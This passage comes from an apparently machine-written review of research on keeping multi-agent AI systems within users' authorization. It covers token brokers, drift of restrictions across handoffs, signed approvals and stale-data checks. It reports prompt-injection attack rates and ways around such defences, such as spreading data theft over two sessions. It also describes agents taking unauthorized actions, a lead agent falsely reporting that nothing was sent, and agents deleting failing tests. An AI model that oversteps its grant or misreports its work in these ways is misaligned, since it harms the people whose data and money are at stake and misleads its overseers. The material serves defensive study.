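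They applied these to three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, the three frameworks met none of the requirements, while MCP met one fully and five in part:

| Requirement | MCP by default |
|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a person | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
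| Tokens work only for their holder | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation quickly reaches every checkpoint | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly |

Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of a model, and observed that forbidden calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. For MCP, they only read the specification. The MCP results are also somewhat uncertain, because a second table in the paper rates MCP differently on key changes, revocation and logging.

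The finding is that the three frameworks give no protection by default. None of them claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add their own restrictions, such as CrewAI's tool lists. Practice may also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live servers offered tools without any authentication.

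Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. Each time one agent passes authority to another, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is bound to the receiving agent. It checks every tool call against the token. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers had expected, an attacker who could impersonate an agent could still use a token stolen from it.

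They also measured how many actions a compromised subagent could perform in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. With a copy of the full credential, it could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5, exactly those in its assigned task. The size of this reduction depends on how many actions the researchers included in the environment, and twice as many would make it twice as large. In other systems too, the number of actions available to a subagent through the broker would depend on its task, not on the size of the company's systems.

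The tests didn't use a language model, and the researchers haven't released the broker or connected it to any of the frameworks. The tests therefore show that the token rules work as designed, but not whether agents can still do their jobs under them. The paper also reports that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, which it defines as misuse of authority that an agent legitimately holds. But a broker that only compares calls with tokens can stop such an attack only if the attack needs a call that the token doesn't allow.

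### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

A system that can both read suppliers' bank details and email outsiders could leak those details, whether two agents hold one permission each or one agent needs both for its task. Listing both permissions in a token doesn't prevent the leak, and neither does checking each call separately.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the Agentic Principal Chain, which keeps a history of the whole session outside the model and a list of forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and sending something outside the company. The history covers every agent in the chain, so splitting the actions between agents doesn't get around the rule.

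The forbidden combinations travel down the chain with the permissions. The permissions cover resources, types of action and classes of data. The system works out a subagent's authority from its parent's limits and those of its own role:

$$\text{permissions}_{\text{subagent}} = \text{permissions}_{\text{parent}} \cap \text{permissions}_{\text{role}}$$
$$\text{prohibitions}_{\text{subagent}} = \text{prohibitions}_{\text{parent}} \cup \text{prohibitions}_{\text{role}}$$

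The subagent gets only the permissions on both lists, but it is subject to the prohibitions on either.

Before each action, the system makes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action is within the agent's permissions and budgets, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and the current policy, so nobody can replay an old one.
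4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action and its values.
5. The log is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of forbidden pairs includes, for each such outcome, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. When an agent proposes the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the system refuses. The proof also requires the system to decide on one action at a time. Otherwise, one agent could read while another sends, before either action was in the history.

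The tests assumed that an attack had already fooled the model. When Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs, the system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the type of work, to zero. It also blocked all 544 cases of data theft in InjecAgent. But when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of those cases succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on the list being complete. An attacker can also get around the system by reading data in one session and sending it in the next, because the history resets each session.

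Some tasks require a combination of actions that a rule forbids. For example, a rule against sending money after reading outside documents would block every vendor payment, as would a similar rule in PCAS. The declared task can lift such a rule, but then the rule no longer protects against a forged invoice.

The checks also prevented some legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of a task and an attack, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer user tasks when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person approved those actions. Real users would have to read the requests, and they might approve dangerous ones too. On the same benchmark, Progent, which checks calls against a policy but has no list of forbidden combinations, also reduced attack success to zero, with a similar loss of completed tasks. The AgentDojo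 results therefore don't show that tracking combinations works better than good rules on single calls.

### Misuse within the grant

These designs guarantee that an agent can't exceed its grant, even if an attacker completely controls the model. In DelegateGuard, for example, whenever an agent moves data, a chain of active tokens links that action to the user's original grant, and no token permits more than the one above it. This guarantee holds only if every action passes through the monitor, the data labels are correct and the original grant is no broader than what the user authorized.

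Limits on delegated authority don't prevent an agent from misusing the authority it was given. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a monitor ignores the content of messages and permits a harmless comment on a public website, it must also permit a comment that contains a secret when the agent, purpose, labels, operation and destination are the same. A filter that reads the content can catch the secret, but the one they tested also blocked so many legitimate messages that agents completed only 20% of harmless tasks.

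An attack can also succeed through a single harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. In Muruaga's InjecAgent tests, 60.4% of attacks that aimed to do direct harm still succeeded for this reason. Likewise, if a forged account number gets into batch 52 and the user approves the batch without noticing, the payment agent will have a valid token to pay the forger.

The result also depends on how much the first grant allows. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked exactly as before. A grant can also be too narrow. In tests by Xu and colleagues, passing a steadily narrowing policy down the chain blocked work that users had asked for and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

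## Do the user's limits survive being passed between agents?

A capability token can stop the payment agent from paying a batch that the token doesn't cover, but an agent with a valid token must still decide whether to use it, based on instructions that usually come from another agent. *Authorization drift* is the weakening or loss of a user's restriction as a task passes between agents. Xu and colleagues measured this drift in MASDRIFT, classifying a restriction after each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent. A message that treats the restriction as already satisfied counts as weakening it.

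### A restriction over three handoffs

Suppose the finance user writes: "Prepare the batch, but nothing goes out until I've approved it." Even with no attacker involved, the agents could then pass on these messages:

| Handoff | Message | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent to invoice agent | "Check the pending payments. The batch goes out after approval." | The message doesn't say whose approval |
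| Invoice agent to drafting agent | "All fourteen invoices are valid. Build the batch, subject to the usual approval." | The ban has become a routine step |
| Drafting agent to payment agent | "Batch 52 is complete. Approval is outstanding but shouldn't hold up today's run. Please process." | The missing approval no longer stops the payment |

Each rewording looks harmless compared with the one before it. All three messages mention approval, so a program that searched for the word would find nothing wrong.

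*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loss in 1,296 simulated runs. It divided each restriction into four parts: the instruction to stop, the condition for going ahead, the person who can lift the restriction, and what to do in the meantime. A reviewing agent first identified the restriction correctly. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executing agent chose an action without access to the original policy.

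When the handoff contained the whole restriction, no agent took a forbidden action. When the handoff left a pending approval for the next agent to resolve, the restriction was weakened or missing in 76.7% of handoffs, and 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Repeated summarising weakened or removed the restriction more often (97.2%), but fewer runs ended in a forbidden action (31.9%). The experiment shows how restrictions can be lost, but its rates don't measure how common the loss is, because the researchers designed the rewordings to stress-test the restriction and instructed the executing agent not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop.

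The study also tested ways to repair 64 mostly weakened handoffs. Without repairs, agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring all four parts of the restriction reduced this to zero, and restoring everything except the instruction to stop reduced it to 7.0%. Telling the executing agent to check for authorization reduced it to 1.6%, but this left the handoff unchanged, so another agent that read the same message later could still take the forbidden action.

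### MASDRIFT's tasks and teams

MASDRIFT lets agents write their own handoffs. Its 600 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and legal work. An average task has about four required steps, three actions that need the user's approval, and eleven tools. In the vendor-payment task, the agents must not pay anyone, email the vendors, change a payment's status or post to the ledger until the user approves.

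Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with nine coordination structures:

- One agent worked alone with all the tools.
- In four *peer networks*, any agent could hand the task to any other. Three of them had two, four or eight identical agents, and one had four agents with different roles.
- In four *supervisor trees*, supervisors divided the task and workers at the bottom carried it out. Three of them had one, two or three levels of supervisors, and one had two levels and different roles.

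There were six model configurations. Five used the same model for every agent, and the sixth combined a strong lead with weaker workers. The researchers ran all nine structures without a defence, then the eight multi-agent structures with each of two defences. That gives

$$600 \times 6 \times (9+8+8) = 90{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

This is the published total, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol seem to cover only 200 tasks, which would make the true total about 80,000. The model's percentages in the main results are all multiples of 0.5, and its token totals also fit 200 tasks. Each combination of task, structure, model and defence was run only once, so small differences mean little.

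### Trees finish more and overstep more

These are the averages for the five configurations with a single model and no defence. A task counts as completed only if the agents finished every required step.

| Structure | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% | 6 |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% | 10 |
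| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% | 10 |
| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% | 10 |
| Tree, one level | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% | 15 |
| Tree, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% | 33 |
| Tree, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% | 69 |

When the teams with different roles are included, supervisor trees completed 97.1% of tasks and took unauthorized actions in 11.7%, while peer networks completed 86.1% and took unauthorized actions in 0.7%. Single agents took unauthorized actions in at most 1% of tasks with every model. The third level of supervisors barely raised the completion rate but increased the rate of unauthorized actions by 8.1 percentage points.

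Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervisors. The first agent in a peer network receives the user's request and can act on it directly, whereas a worker in a tree receives only a supervisor's version of it. The number of workers doesn't explain the difference, since a network of eight peers had far fewer unauthorized actions than a tree with eight workers.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate, because deeper trees also had more agents, more handoffs and more tool calls. About one in 200 tool calls was unauthorized in trees with one level, compared with about one in 90 in trees with two or three. The number of unauthorized calls therefore rose more from one level to two than the extra calls would explain, but the rise from two to three roughly matches the doubling in total calls.

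The instructions also differed. Workers in trees were told to complete their part "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, but peers were not. This could have raised both completion and overstepping in the trees. The results are good evidence against trees built and prompted this way, but trees with more cautious instructions might do better.

Single agents also overstep more when nobody has stated the limits. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. The most capable models crossed a limit in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they didn't need. For example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email searched a manager's mailbox for more material. Many of these limits were unwritten professional norms. MASDRIFT's users say what they want to approve,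 so its low rate for single agents applies to explicit restrictions.

### Where the restriction goes missing

Xu and colleagues had another model read the handoffs and judge whether the restriction had reached the agents that acted. When it hadn't, the restriction was lost at the first handoff in 88.2% of cases, and the figure was 71.9% even in trees with three levels. The start of a subagent's task is therefore a good place for a check, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Giving supervisors a template with a heading for the user's limits isn't enough, because the supervisors in these tests already had one.

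In one recorded run, only half the team kept the user's restriction. A user at a clinic asked for a child's immunization record to be prepared for a school, with a nurse to review it before anything was sent. The lead agent passed the request and the restriction on correctly to two supervisors. One supervisor forwarded an empty message, and both of its workers sent the record to the school. In the other branch, a worker received the restriction, stopped at the draft and asked the user. The lead then incorrectly reported that nothing had been sent. The test software partly caused the empty message, because it forwarded whatever the supervisor had last written, even if that was nothing.

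Lost or weakened restrictions don't explain most of the unauthorized actions, though. In three-level trees running Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took unauthorized actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judging model detected a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. It detected 83% of the losses in a sample labelled by people, so its errors probably account for only part of this gap. Some agents apparently received the restriction and violated it anyway. MASDRIFT therefore provides stronger evidence that delegation through supervisors leads to unauthorized actions than that lost or weakened restrictions cause them.

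The file deletions of July 2026 are also a doubtful example, though Xu and colleagues present them as a real case of the problem. OpenAI's statement (reproduced by Willison) and Joey Kudish's account (reported by Ticong) both describe wrong file locations, not a lost restriction.

### A strong lead with weaker workers

Companies can save money by having an expensive model plan the work and cheaper models carry it out. In MASDRIFT's mixed team, GPT-5.6 Sol was the lead and GPT-5.4 Nano filled every other role, including any supervisors below it.

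| Team | Restriction weakened or lost | Unauthorized actions, all multi-agent structures | Unauthorized actions, trees only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 44.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Nano throughout | 1.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Sol leading Nano | 47.1% | 12.5% | 24.9% |

The mixed team did worse than a team made up of either model alone. Sol often left out the restriction when it delegated. Sol workers still rarely took the reserved action, but Nano workers were more likely to. In one run, Sol wrote about 1,700 characters of instructions for a medical note and asked for the note to be marked for the doctor's signature, but didn't say that nobody should send it yet. Three Nano workers each sent it to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside system.

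A company that tested Sol alone, or in a team of Sol agents, would have seen almost no unauthorized actions and could have wrongly concluded that Sol was safe to lead other models. Xu and colleagues argue that the solution is to change the system's design, not to buy a better model. Their own results are partly at odds with this, since using Sol for every agent reduced the rate in trees to 1.0%. But those workers often lacked the restriction, so the user's protection depended on their caution. The all-Sol team also appears to have run only a third of the tasks, which would make the comparison slightly uneven.

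### Two defences

Both defences in MASDRIFT begin with a separate model that reads the user's request and the names and descriptions of the tools. It has no access to the benchmark's answer key. It writes one rule for each tool, stating what the tool may be used on and when. For the vendor payments, three of the rules were, in shortened form:

```
draft the batch            this week's validated payments     now
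issue a payment            payments in the approved batch     after approval
search the policy manual   outside the task                   never
```

Before a call runs, a monitor gives it two scores. The first is 0 if the call fits the rule's scope, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The second depends on when the rule allows the call, with 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The monitor then uses the higher score, allowing the call at 0, asking the user at 1 and refusing the call at 2. For example, a payment from the right batch fits the scope but needs approval, so it scores 0 and 1 and the monitor asks the user.

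The first defence, called Source, keeps this original policy $P_0$ outside the team and checks every call against it, so nothing the agents write to one another changes the rule for payments.

The second, called Chain, gives each receiving agent its own policy. At every handoff, a model writes a new version, which may keep or narrow each rule. Ordinary software rejects any attempt to widen one. After $k$ handoffs, the monitor uses the last policy in the series

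$$P_0 \sqsupseteq P_1 \sqsupseteq \cdots \sqsupseteq P_k$$

where $\sqsupseteq$ means "allows at least as much as".

The table gives the results across the eight multi-agent structures, in the order no defence, Source, Chain:

| Team | Tasks with an unauthorized action (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 94.0 / 94.7 / 87.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6 / 3.1 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 93.0 / 65.6 |
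| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2 / 2.0 / 0.0 | 90.0 / 91.2 / 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 / 5.2 / 0.2 | 84.5 / 80.4 / 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5 / 2.0 / 0.0 | 94.2 / 89.7 / 57.9 |

Source lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Chain prevented nearly all unauthorized actions but lowered completion by up to 36.3 points, because it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls a team needed for its task. Source blocked at most 3.5% of those calls.

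The test overstates the unauthorized actions remaining under Source, because no real user took part and the software approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every request, the rate fell to 0.1% or less for every team. Refusing lowered completion by up to a further 1.1 points for five teams and by a further 5.8 for the all-Sol team. The monitor requested confirmation for fewer than 3% of calls, so a real user would have had few prompts to read. The defended agents also had text about the policy in their prompts, so part of Source's benefit may come from that reminder.

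### Why Chain blocked so much

If no handoff narrowed the policy, $P_k$ would equal $P_0$, and Chain would give the same verdicts as Source. The difference between Chain and Source therefore comes from the narrowing, not from carrying a policy down the chain.

The narrowing model had to predict which tools later agents would need without seeing the user's request. It received the sender's policy, the part of the task being delegated, the receiving agent's role and the list of tools. If a supervisor asked for "a check of this week's invoices", the model might rule out drafting the batch, and no later agent could restore that permission. An invalid rule also led to a stricter one, and when branches of the work came together, the strictest rule applied. Accumulated errors could therefore only make the limits too strict.

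DelegateGuard, Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor, also prevents authority from growing as agents delegate, but a program checks each delegation and the first grant comes from a template for that kind of task. In scripted runs of five office workflows, some with two delegations in a row, it blocked no legitimate action. This is a much easier test than MASDRIFT because the researchers knew the workflows in advance. When they deliberately left one necessary operation out of the grants, the monitor blocked all 45 harmless runs.

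So the MASDRIFT result is evidence against having a model narrow permissions at each handoff without seeing the user's request. It provides little evidence about capability tokens whose limits come from a template or from the user. Nobody has yet tested such tokens on MASDRIFT's tasks, where suitable templates would be harder to write. For the vendor payments, a company could both use tokens to keep the payment tool away from most agents and do a final check of each payment against the user's request.

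### Constraint drift more broadly

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, place authorization drift within a wider problem they call *constraint drift*. They argue that a safety rule has force only if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the authority for that action, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision. A rule can lose force in five ways:

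- An agent's memory or summary leaves it out or blurs it. "Do not delete outside auth" (the folder for login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- Delegation widens an agent's authority, so that permission to read becomes permission to edit.
- Private information passes through messages, shared memory or tool calls.
- The log records an action but not why it was allowed.
- Training or the pursuit of task success rewards agents for bending the rule, for example by deleting a test that fails.

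*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can look identical even when the same actions belonged to different delegations, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which delegation an action came from.

Li and colleagues propose storing each important rule as a signed record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date. Software outside the agents would check every critical action against the current records. Source works similarly, but its policy stays fixed for the whole task. With versioned records, the finance user could add "don't pay the paper supplier yet" halfway through, and the system would refuse any payment request based on the older rules.

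Their evidence covers only part of this proposal. They applied a simple version to 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks. Private information appeared in messages between agents or in shared memory in 68.8% of runs, and filtering only the final answers left that figure unchanged. Checking the messages and memory as well reduced it to 4.6%. But the researchers edited recordings rather than running agents, so they couldn't measure whether the agents would still have finished their work. They also didn't test delegation. One overly strict version of the policy removed all forbidden information, but also removed every permitted detail from the final answers.

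One objection is that some instructions, such as "be careful with this data", can't become records of this kind. Li and colleagues, who give this example, reply that only rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need a precise form, and that people can handle the rest. Someone must still notice which vague instructions matter. MASDRIFT doesn't test this step, because every user in it says clearly what the agents must leave for approval.

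## Does a valid approval show that the claim behind an action is true?

Even when every agent receives the user's restriction and the payment agent waits for approval as instructed, that approval can rest on a false claim. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent forwards a signed message stating that a $100 expense has been approved, but the company's record shows that it hasn't. The signature can be genuine, and the signer can be authorized to approve expenses. A payment tool that checks only the signature will pay.

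### Delivering, approving and executing

Zhu and colleagues separate three relations that are easy to run together:

- The communication graph $G_C$ records which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorization structure $G_A$ lists, for each protected action, the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough.
- The execution graph $G_E$ records which agents can request the action, and whether the tool demands a valid approval before it acts.

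In the vendor-payment example, the drafting agent can send the batch to the payment agent, but it can't approve the batch or call the payment tool. The payment agent can request the payment but can't approve it.

Suppose the company requires approval from any two of three signers: the finance manager, a purchasing agent and an audit agent. The payment tool accepts a proof $\pi$ for a payment $x$ only if it passes this check:

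$$\text{Verify}_x(\pi) = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Bind}_x(\pi) \wedge \text{Fresh}(\pi) \wedge \exists Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x : Q \subseteq S(\pi)\big]$$

$\text{Bind}_x$ means that the signatures cover this claim, this version of the batch and this action. $\text{Fresh}$ means that the proof is within its time limit. $S(\pi)$ is the set of signers with authentic signatures, so two signatures from the same agent count once. $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the list of sufficient groups, which here contains the three possible pairs. Both members of at least one pair must be in $S(\pi)$.

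This is a structural check. The formula doesn't include whether the goods arrived or who owns the bank account, so its result is the same whether the claim is true or false.

### How many signers have to fail

Requiring more signatures makes a false approval harder to obtain. Zhu and colleagues measure this with the *authority cut*, the smallest number of compromised signers who can produce a valid proof of a false claim:

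$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

The cut is one if a single signer is enough and two if the rule requires two of three.

To see what this is worth, assume that an attacker controls each signer with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. With a single signer, the risk of a valid false approval is 5%. With two of three, it is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

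The cut alone does not determine the risk, though. A rule that requires two particular signers also has a cut of two, but its risk is $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, because the attacker has only one pair to target instead of three.

The calculation assumes that signers fail independently, and the authority cut also assumes that an honest signer never signs an unsupported false claim. Both assumptions are doubtful for language-model agents. An honest agent that has read a forged invoice may approve the payment even though no attacker has its signing key. In the calculation, that agent is equivalent to a compromised one. As with separation of duties, signers that share a model or a source also tend to make the same mistakes.

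If a shared fault misleads all three signers 2% of the time, the risk can't fall below 2%, even if all three have to sign. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* that two engineering simulations that agree are not independent evidence if both used the same faulty model of the part. For the vendor payments, a signer that asks the bank who owns the account would be a stronger check than another agent reading the vendor file.

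### What the payment gate stopped and what it let through

Zhu and colleagues tested these distinctions on simulated tasks. Each task had a version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false, and the agent usually saw identical text in both. They recorded separately whether the model requested the protected action and whether the tool carried it out.

In a study of 48 tasks, each model faced 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof:

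| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros are expected because the tool is designed to refuse every invalid proof. The requests are more informative because two of the four models requested the action in more than half of these cases, and a system without the gate would have carried it out. Counting only completed actions would make all four models look equally safe.

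After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the current official record, and it always chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation.

The gate gives no protection when the proof is valid but the claim is false. In a test with Llama on 80 tasks, the researchers varied the number of compromised signers. None of the false claims led to the action when that number was below the authority cut, but all of them did once it reached the cut. The result was the same whether approval required a single signer, two signers or two of three.

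Only Llama took part in the full test. Claude and Nemotron had failed a pilot that also screened for expected behaviour, which can exclude a model for being cautious. The result therefore confirms how the gate works but doesn't show how often models in general would act on a false claim.

Stricter rules may also stop legitimate work. In an earlier study, Claude requested the action under the two-of-three rule in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true.

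### Signs of approval and the models' behaviour

The evidence that signatures make models more confident or more careful when they should be is poor. In a study of 24 tasks, adding an authenticated delegation to a message made Claude choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were about as large when the claim was true.

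The credential made the models more willing to act, and equally so whether the claim was true or false. The models had no way of telling true claims from false ones, so this wasn't a failure of reasoning, but it shows the danger of treating a credential as evidence that a claim is true.

Other labels had inconsistent effects. In a study of 60 tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared an unsigned claim with one that came with a verified sender identity:

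- Claude never chose the action in either case.
- Llama chose it in 95% to 98% of cases with or without the identity.
- Nemotron chose it in about half of cases without the identity and in none with it, whether the claim was true or false.

Metadata that conferred no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, again for true and false claims alike. Developers therefore can't rely on a "verified" label in the prompt to make a model appropriately careful, and the tool itself should check credentials.

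A message's wording mattered more than its route. When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, which the researchers defined as a difference of at least ten points. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, one change of route lowered GPT-5.4's rate of false actions by 33 points, while Llama's rose slightly. This fits the findings on authorization drift, where the damage also came from what agents wrote when passing on a task.

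### Facts that change after the approval

A claim can be true when the user approves it and false when the payment runs. Suppose the payment agent reads version 17 of a supplier's record at 10:00. At 10:05, before the payment goes out, a colleague edits the record, which makes it version 18. The edit could be a new phone number or a block on the supplier for suspected fraud.

Software can check for this in two ways, with different results:

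| Check just before payment | New phone number | Supplier blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Version check: is the record still version 17? | Refuse | Refuse |
| Condition check: is the supplier still active, with the same account? | Allow | Refuse |

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared such checks on 16 operations in a real database, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. They made each change just before the write, which is the worst moment for it. In the 1,600 cases where the change was harmless, a check on the record's version blocked 80% of the actions, and a check for any change anywhere in the system blocked all of them. The condition check blocked none. All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered.

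The timing of the check also matters. When the software checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. That is a worst case, because the researchers forced the change to happen between the two steps. With more natural timing, at most 0.2% were unsafe. The checks that worked were part of the write itself, so nothing could change in between.

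The condition check can only catch hazards that somebody thought to write conditions for. The researchers tried five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, such as granting a role after the approval for it had expired, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three of them. The other two involved changes to a different table, such as a used-up quota, and no check caught them. For payments, the version check may be the better choice despite its false alarms, since a refused payment only requires reading the record again.

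Approvals are often stored in a different system from the data they apply to. In a test with eleven conditions, software checked authorization in that system and then wrote to the database. About one in eleven writes (9.1%) was unsafe because someone had revoked the authorization after the check. That share matches one condition out of eleven, so the check probably failed nearly every time someone revoked authorization before the write. A payment service can avoid this by confirming the approval in the same step as the payment.

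The version number must come from the software. When the check used the number the agent had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models had written the wrong number and it happened to match the changed record. When the software kept the number it had read from the record, there were no unsafe writes.

Zheng and colleagues also examined what agents do after a refusal. In 1,839 cases where trying again could never be safe, they varied the explanation:

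| What the agent received | Share that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, plus the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, plus its current value | 1.6% |

This supports explaining refusals, as MENTOR does, rather than giving only a notice like Claude Code's "Blocked by classifier". However, the four models were small, and larger ones may need less help. The software would have refused the repeated attempts anyway, so the explanation mainly reduces wasted effort.

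### Doubt that disappears at a handoff

Sometimes an agent is unsure of a claim but passes it on without saying so. Suppose an invoice comes from "Nordic Paper", and the vendor file contains two companies with nearly that name. The invoice agent picks the first on little evidence and enters "vendor 118". It would have entered the same thing if there had been only one possible match, so the drafting agent has no reason to doubt the number.

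*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *confidence laundering* for what happens when an agent puts an uncertain decision into a tidy form, such as a completed field or a well-formed tool call, and the next agent relies on it more than the evidence justifies. The next agent can check what it receives for signs of trouble, but it can't tell that the earlier agent was choosing between two candidates.

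The problem grows as other work builds on the decision. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assumption can be harmless while agents are still discussing a design, but later agents treat it as settled once another agent has written code that depends on it.

Shi and colleagues propose passing doubt along with a decision by sending part of the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before it settles on an answer. They argue that a confidence score or a written note loses too much, because a score doesn't explain what was uncertain and a note depends on how the model happens to phrase it.

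In one test, researchers asked a small model, Qwen-1.5B, the same questions several times and treated widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. The model's internal state predicted this uncertainty better than the answer alone, a score, or a written remark did.

That is a narrow basis for redesigning how agents communicate, because the test used one small model answering quiz-like questions, and no agent had to act on the result. Companies also often can't access the internals of the models they use, and one model can't necessarily use another's internal state. Shi and colleagues accept that scores and notes are useful when the risk is easy to put into words. In the invoice example, the note "two vendors match, check the tax number" would be enough, and a fixed rule could send any invoice with such a note to a person.

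Passing on a model's uncertainty helps only if the model reported some. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, 87% of the models' proposals came with confidence in the highest band, and confidence hardly predicted whether an action was safe. This is unsurprising, because the record had changed without the model receiving the update, so its confidence could rest on facts that were no longer true.

### How rarely agents check each other

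The receiving agent could make up for this by checking the claim itself, but agents hardly ever do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor with recent models. Agents occasionally repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

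False claims spread easily, including honest mistakes. One agent reported that it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a shell command. When an agent wrongly reports that it has no access, the others tend to believe it and stop trying. A legal agent listed an expert report as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that had it. An outside reader would need the logs to tell whether this was a mistake or a deliberate omission.

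Each agent in these runs had its own private files, so in some cases it probably couldn't check whether a claim was true. The study therefore shows less about agents within a single company, because they can often open the same records.

An older study did look at agents that worked as one team. For MAST, a classification of failures, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the breakdown:

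| Verification problem | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The agent checked its output incorrectly | 9.1% |
| The agent checked incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| The agent stopped before the task was finished | 6.2% |

Incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing ones, so it matters what a verifier agent checks, not just whether the system has one. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that adding a check against the task's overall goal improved success by 15.6 percent in the MAST study.

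The frameworks in that study failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The models used are now well out of date, so those rates aren't a reliable guide to current systems. But the more recent runs studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that better models still accept claims without checking them.

Dividing work into a fixed sequence can make agents even less likely to check one another's evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which a chain of agents settled on a confident probability, though none of the later agents had checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

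### Checking the work instead of the message

Another way to check a claim is to inspect the work itself. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has to widen the channels in a cooling plate. The design software correctly reports that it has saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide. Only someone who opens the file and checks the width will notice the failure.

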